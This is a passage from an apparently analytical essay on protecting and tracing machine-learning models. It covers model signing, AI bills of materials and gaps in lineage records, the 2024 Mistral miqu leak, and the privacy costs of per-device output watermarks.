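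The signature is even easier to get around. In the OpenSSF format it is a separate file, so that producers can sign a model without modifying it. A thief can delete that file and the model will still work. The thief can also sign the stolen model with a new key, and the new signature will be valid.

CoSAI lists the protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, because nobody could falsely present a model as the work of a producer that signs all its models. But signing doesn't prevent a rival from selling the stolen classifier as its own. Buyers could make this harder by refusing unsigned models, since the thief would then have to sign under some identity, though it might be that of a shell company.

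Signatures do have one clear advantage over device marks: anyone with the public key can check them. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, points out that providers run the watermarks and fingerprints themselves, and that attackers who query a watermarked service can forge or remove its marks.

### Component inventories and missing ancestry

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an inventory for AI should contain. For each model, the inventory should include the name, identifier, version, producer, hash and lineage, including any models that the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. The French cybersecurity agency expects the list to change as AI develops (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*,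 2026).

The organisation can choose its own number as the identifier, so the camera maker could give each copy a different one and record it in the registry. But a thief can write a new inventory and leave the lineage blank.

Honest developers usually leave the entry blank, so a blank one doesn't look suspicious. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. A model trained from scratch has no base model to name, but every trained model has training data, so more than nine in ten of the records were incomplete.

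Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every inventory had the required fields, but these cover little more than the inventory's structure and the model's identity. Details such as limitations and environmental impact were often missing. The study measured only whether fields had content, so a false entry would count as complete.

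Even careful developers may not know everything that went into their models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a tool that searches papers, code and model descriptions for the models and datasets used to build a language model, and then for the ones used to build those. On four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies that passed a check, compared with 314 for the best general-purpose AI system tested. Some chains had eight links, and the developers hadn't known about some of the dependencies.

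One of the four, SmolLM3, was trained on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier. That classifier was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3, but SmolLM3's own description doesn't mention Llama 3. In a wider count of 1,654 dependencies, only 28 involved one model's weights passing into another, so tools that compare weights, such as Cisco's, would miss nearly all the dependencies. A language model checked the entries in the count, so some may be wrong, but the true total is probably higher because the count includes only what developers have published somewhere.

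These gaps also matter for tracing. Suppose a foundry sells a dataset of castings together with its camera's scores, and a rival trains a model on it without knowing where the scores came from. The model could inherit the camera's mark even though the rival never had access to a camera. The maker should ask the rival about its training data before treating the match as evidence of theft.

### The Mistral leak

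Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A few days later, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. According to VentureBeat, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and called the leaked copy "quantised (and watermarked)". Quantising a model means rounding its weights to save memory.

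This could be a rare example of a successful trace, but the public evidence doesn't show that the watermark identified the source. Neither Mensch, VentureBeat, nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* explained how Mistral found the customer. The watermark may have been the same in every copy, in which case it could only have shown that the model was Mistral's.

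Mistral also had easier ways to find the source. Mensch wrote that the company had made the model for a few selected customers, so it had a short list of suspects. In *Might consider attribution*, the Hugging Face discussion under the leaked files, a commenter claimed that Mistral had given some partners a quantised version. If so, the file's format might have shortened the list further. The customer may also have owned up.

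If the watermark differed between customers, it could tolerate many wrong bits. With ten customers, 50-bit keys and a limit of 13 wrong bits, an unrelated model would match one of the customers' keys at most 0.5% of the time.

Mistral's public response was mild. Mensch joked on Hugging Face that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder saw no sign that the company planned to have the files removed. Commenters asked for the employee's name, but nobody gave it. Mistral's restraint was sensible, because the model was already out of date and other users had converted and reshared the files. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the leak as inadvertent, which is hard to reconcile with Mensch's account of an over-enthusiastic employee. A supplier deciding whether to keep a customer would want to know whether the leak was deliberate.

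### Marks that expose the user

PUF-Logit's constant offsets work as a permanent serial number on everything the device produces. Suppose a foundry contributes photographs and its camera's logits to an anonymous study of casting defects. The camera's maker could run its clean model on the same photographs, subtract those logits from the camera's, recover the key and use it to look up the foundry.

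A competitor with a camera of the same model could do part of this without the registry. It would run the anonymous dataset's photographs through its own camera and subtract the resulting logits from those in the dataset, which would give the difference between the two cameras' offsets. If a second anonymous dataset gave the same difference, both datasets probably came from the same foundry.

Lyu and colleagues define three parties in their design: the owner, the authorised devices and the attacker. The design doesn't account for an honest user who doesn't want the owner to identify their data. This may be a minor concern for a factory camera, where the licence can settle it, but it is a serious objection for a phone or a medical instrument, where the user may be a patient. Marks in the weights are much less intrusive because they hardly affect ordinary outputs. An ownership mark is the same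 for everyone, so it avoids the problem but can't trace a leak to a customer.

The simplest safeguard is to leave detailed scores out of the files that users share, since verdicts and rounded percentages hide most of the mark. If users need detailed scores, the maker could use a secret pattern that changes with each image, which would prevent outsiders, but not the maker, from linking two datasets.

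Changing the key every month would make it harder to link outputs over time, but it would also weaken tracing, because a student model trained on six months of outputs would learn a blend of six keys. Changing the key only at resale weakens tracing less and keeps a new holder's outputs from looking like the previous holder's.

The maker could also split the registry, keeping the list that links keys to serial numbers and having an independent registrar keep the list that links serial numbers to customers. The registrar would release a name only after the maker documented a match that met the agreed threshold, and would log each request for an auditor to review. This would limit snooping and misuse by the maker's staff without weakening the mark.

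The names of past holders are harder to deal with. The maker needs them to trace a copy that appears after a camera is retired, but keeping them forever would mean holding personal information long after the model has lost its value. A reasonable compromise is for the registrar to keep the names sealed while the model is worth stealing, and then delete them.
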